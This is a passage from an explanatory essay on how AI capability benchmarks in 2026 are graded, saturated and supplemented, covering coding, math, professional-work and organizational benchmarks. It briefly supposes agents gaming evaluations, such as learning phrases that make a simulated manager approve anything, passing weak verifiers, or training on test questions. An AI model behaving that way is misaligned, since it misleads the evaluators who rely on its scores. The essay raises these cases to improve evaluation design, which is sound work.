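MirrorCode can be this precise because the finished program already exists, but real projects rarely start with a perfect example of the result. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that grades code, including its design, by the standards of open-source maintainers. Its reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 led both versions, but its score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and the spread among six models grew from 7.6 points to 21.6. The longer tasks may have separated the models better, although Cognition also made the grading stricter. Stricter grading of design brings back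 the risk of false fails, since maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the patches their own projects had accepted. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a stake in what counts as good code.

### Results that people must judge

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, the official judges graded AI proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs. Burnham describes the process as unusually thorough. Two judges score every solution from a detailed rubric, which they refine as unexpected answers come in, and a procedure exists for disputing the result. Google's anonymously submitted solutions earned a gold medal. The organizers had spent decades developing this process, so the AI test needed no new grading system.

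Epoch AI suggests using other existing contests in the same way. A model could try to win a short-story competition, publish a law review article or earn a best paper award at a machine learning conference. The main drawback is that judging takes experts' time, and some academic fields already have too few reviewers. Burnham proposes that AI companies pay for that time. The standard for winning would also vary more than at the Olympiad, because it depends on who else enters that year. A developer could submit a hundred stories and report only the one that won, so organizers would need to limit entries and record them in advance.

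Two benchmarks of professional work use human graders. OpenAI's GDPval collects self-contained office tasks from many occupations. The Remote Labor Index uses jobs from the freelance website Upwork. Its graders see the customer's request, the work the customer accepted and the model's version, and judge whether the customer would probably have accepted the model's version too. In the podcast, recorded before MirrorCode's release, Burnham said that GDPval was close to saturated but that models were far from finishing the Remote Labor Index. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, submitted an unrecognizable blob.

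Graders need little expertise to reject an obvious failure, such as a shapeless blob. As models improve, graders will have to make finer distinctions, so grading will take longer and they will disagree more often. Even mathematicians have this problem. Scientific American reports that a "somewhat murky threshold" left some uncertainty in the final scores of First Proof, a test made up of math research problems.

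CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, studies agents in real settings where nobody can define success precisely in advance. The results are closer to case studies than to scores. Burnham suggests repeating such studies every few months with the same method, to make sudden jumps in ability easier to notice. But each study is slow, and one or two attempts are too few to tell how much of the outcome was luck.

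Tasks that are hard to grade help a benchmark last longer. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so developers can't easily train a model on thousands of similar tasks. This may be part of the reason METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November, even though the same generation of models could finish a week's worth of programming.

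### Difficulty that comes from an organization

GDPval's tasks come from real jobs, but the model gets all the files it needs and works alone. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task's technical difficulty from its organizational difficulty. Its example is an HR employee who has to determine some colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the necessary facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other or are confidential.

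To find out how often benchmarks include such conditions, they had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers or web pages behind 522 prominent benchmarks. Of these, 60% mention at least one of six organizational conditions, 23% claim to include one in the benchmark itself, and 16% measure its effect separately. The share that claim one is growing, from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026. The table shows how many benchmarks claim each condition and how many of those describe a grader that checks how the agent dealt with it:

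| Condition | Claimed | Checked by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered or conflicting information | 66 | 38 |
| Changing circumstances | 45 | 10 |
| Conflicting interests | 44 | 4 |
| Timing and deadlines | 34 | 16 |
| Authority to decide | 27 | 15 |
| Dependence on other work | 19 | 5 |

The contents are usually simpler than these labels imply. "Information" most often means documents that contradict each other, and colleagues hold the missing knowledge in only four of the 66 benchmarks. "Authority" often means a written policy the agent must follow. Only two of the 19 benchmarks with dependence on other work involve colleagues in an organization. Most of the others use a simulated customer, a human collaborator or other players in a game.

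These counts may be too low, because Claude read descriptions of the benchmarks and not the tasks themselves. Two of the four researchers also work for Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made tasks and would benefit from demand for new kinds of benchmark. Still, anyone can check the main finding against the published papers, and it fits what Burnham says about GDPval.

A good organizational benchmark would keep the technical task the same and vary only the conditions around it. τ²-bench, a customer service test, does this by comparing an agent that acts alone with one that has to guide a user through the steps. The agent succeeds substantially less often when it has to guide a user. Simulated colleagues are usually language models, and it is unclear whether they behave enough like people. An agent might also learn which phrases make a simulated manager approve anything.

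### Problems that no expert has solved

Authors can keep automatic grading but drop the requirement that a human can do the task. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer but whose solutions a program can check. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions.

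This task is fully specified. A verifier only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a computer a moment, and any two experts would write verifiers that accept the same grids. But nobody can tell from the definition how hard such a grid is to find. There are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill one in, so a solver can't try them all and needs a clever construction. The difficulty depends on how hard that construction is to discover, which nobody can measure until someone discovers one.

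Some of the problems may be impossible. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that roughly 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a model could submit. It therefore sorts them by how much mathematicians would care about a solution, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", and does not report percentage scores.

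Importance was also hard to judge. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that in March 2026 AI solved its first problem in the collection, a 2019 conjecture that its authors had repeatedly failed to prove. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it no longer seemed notable enough. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also records the removal of two problems whose verifiers could not reliably recognize correct solutions. Credit can be unclear too. A team of three people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix, and on another problem the authors couldn't separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for such cases.

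Anyone can buy the verifiers, though OpenAI was the only buyer when the expanded collection launched in July. Access to the verifiers matters less than it would for an ordinary benchmark, because an object that passes a sound verifier is a real solution no matter how many attempts it took. But if a verifier is weak, a buyer could search for an object that passes without solving the problem.

### The Erdős problems and the proofs of autumn 2026

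Companies usually announce the problems their models solved, not all the ones they tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore gives every model the same 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

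*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more, and every solution to those three cost more than $300. Its score of 3% therefore reflects the price limit as well as its ability. The score also reflects the requirement to use Lean, which can add an enormous amount of work. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

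Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from a single OpenAI release that month. Future models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems and compare models on the remaining 51, but every model it had tested by then scores zero on those by definition. The remaining problems can still be used to detect a stronger model, but not to rank the older ones.

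*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarizes the OpenAI release. The model tried about 4,000 open problems and made progress on 372. It fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried.

With these results, we can ask whether mathematicians could have predicted which problems were hard for AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often paper titles and abstracts mention them. In the six months to December, 32 of the top 100 were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The problems ranked 101 to 300 were solved at almost the same rate as those ranked 31 to 100, and the top ten were solved faster than either group. Fame was evidently a poor predictor of difficulty, although developers probably put more effort into the most famous problems.

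Costs varied even more. By Binder's very uncertain estimates, the computing for a typical solution cost about $110, while a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, cost about $2.7 million. No one could have predicted a difference this large from the problem statements alone.

Optimization tasks don't get used up in this way. In PostTrainBench, for example, agents carry out the final rounds of a language model's training. The versions that human teams trained score 51.1%, and agents can try to beat that score. But each attempt requires a training run, and an obvious shortcut is to train the model on the test questions.

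### Can benchmark builders keep up?

MirrorCode is also the pessimists' best example. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, intended it to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before its release. In early 2026, Cotra expected METR's staff to struggle to write software tasks that could still measure the best agents at the end of the year. METR did add longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues described abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of the update. Lambert (2026) similarly complains in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the strongest models.

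Timing people on the tasks adds to the cost. If two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, and each attempt takes 40 hours, the total is 4,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $600,000, not including the cost of the tasks themselves or of running the models. The work also takes months, during which the models improve.

Benchmark saturation is a more serious problem for safety than for leaderboards. Developers use low scores as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a saturated benchmark can't provide that evidence. When Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, the company asked 16 of its own researchers, who said the model couldn't.

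Burnham and Adamczewski are more optimistic. They expect benchmarks to become more expensive but also more valuable, and Burnham suggests comparing their cost with AI companies' revenue. Even a benchmark that is saturated on release is informative. MirrorCode, for example, showed how much precisely specified work agents can finish. Authors can also release a few trial tasks first and abandon the project if models solve them. More people can speed up much of the remaining work. Adamczewski reluctantly guesses that AI doubles the speed of development, though he and Burnham both find it poor at thinking up good tasks.

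Burnham also has a test for whether benchmarks have run out. If someone wants an AI to do a task today, spends half a day trying to get it to work and fails, that task could become part of a benchmark.

The optimists argue convincingly that benchmarks can keep comparing models as they improve. Optimization tasks have room for better results, games and contests get harder as the opponents improve, and human judges can raise their standards. But these methods don't restore the evidence that safety policies need. To show that a model can't do something dangerous, evaluators need a task that anyone capable of the dangerous act could do, and the model has to fail it despite a serious effort. A model's failure to settle an old conjecture in number theory isn't evidence that it can't break into a hospital's network. An open-ended score doesn't help either unless someone can identify the score at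 which the danger begins.

### What a score can establish

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", Quanta Magazine reports. He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied both where they went wrong and why they drove progress anyway. Benchmarks can be broken and still drive progress if they help researchers choose between methods without measuring the broad abilities in their names. The 2012 ImageNet result, for example, showed that a neural network sorted a particular set of pictures better than its rivals did, but not that it understood pictures.

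Burnham similarly argues that a high GPQA score shows that a model can answer other self-contained science questions of that kind, but does not show that it can do a scientist's job. The name GDPval likewise suggests effects on the whole economy, though most of its tasks would take a person less than a day.

Adamczewski finds the gap between benchmark scores and economic effect more troubling. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected a model that got half of GPQA right to affect the economy much more than such models did. Benchmark authors keep trying to close the gap with more realistic tasks, but Adamczewski suspects that benchmarks cannot capture some of the complexity of long, real projects. The missing organizational conditions could explain part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

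### Alternatives to benchmarks

Once the tasks exist, few other evaluations are as fast as an automatic benchmark. The FrontierMath Erdős run with GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000 and capped each attempt at three days.

Controlled studies are much slower but measure something closer to what people want to know. Researchers randomly decide for each piece of work whether a person may use AI, then compare how long the work takes. These studies usually take months, so the models may be out of date when the results appear. Recruiting skilled people who will work without AI is also expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that measuring time has become harder because many developers now use agents on several tasks at once. If someone supervises three agents for three hours and completes three tasks, each task took three hours by the clock but only one hour of that person's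 time. METR has been looking into analyzing agents' work records automatically, which would need no control group and could keep pace with new models.

Asking experts for their opinions is the fastest and cheapest method, and Anthropic's survey needed only 16 people. But outsiders have reason to distrust employees' opinions of their own company's product, and Adamczewski notes that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

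Outside evaluators can also examine a company from within. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It uses information that no public benchmark contains. Newsroom America summarizes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Outsiders cannot rerun the study as they could a public benchmark, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.
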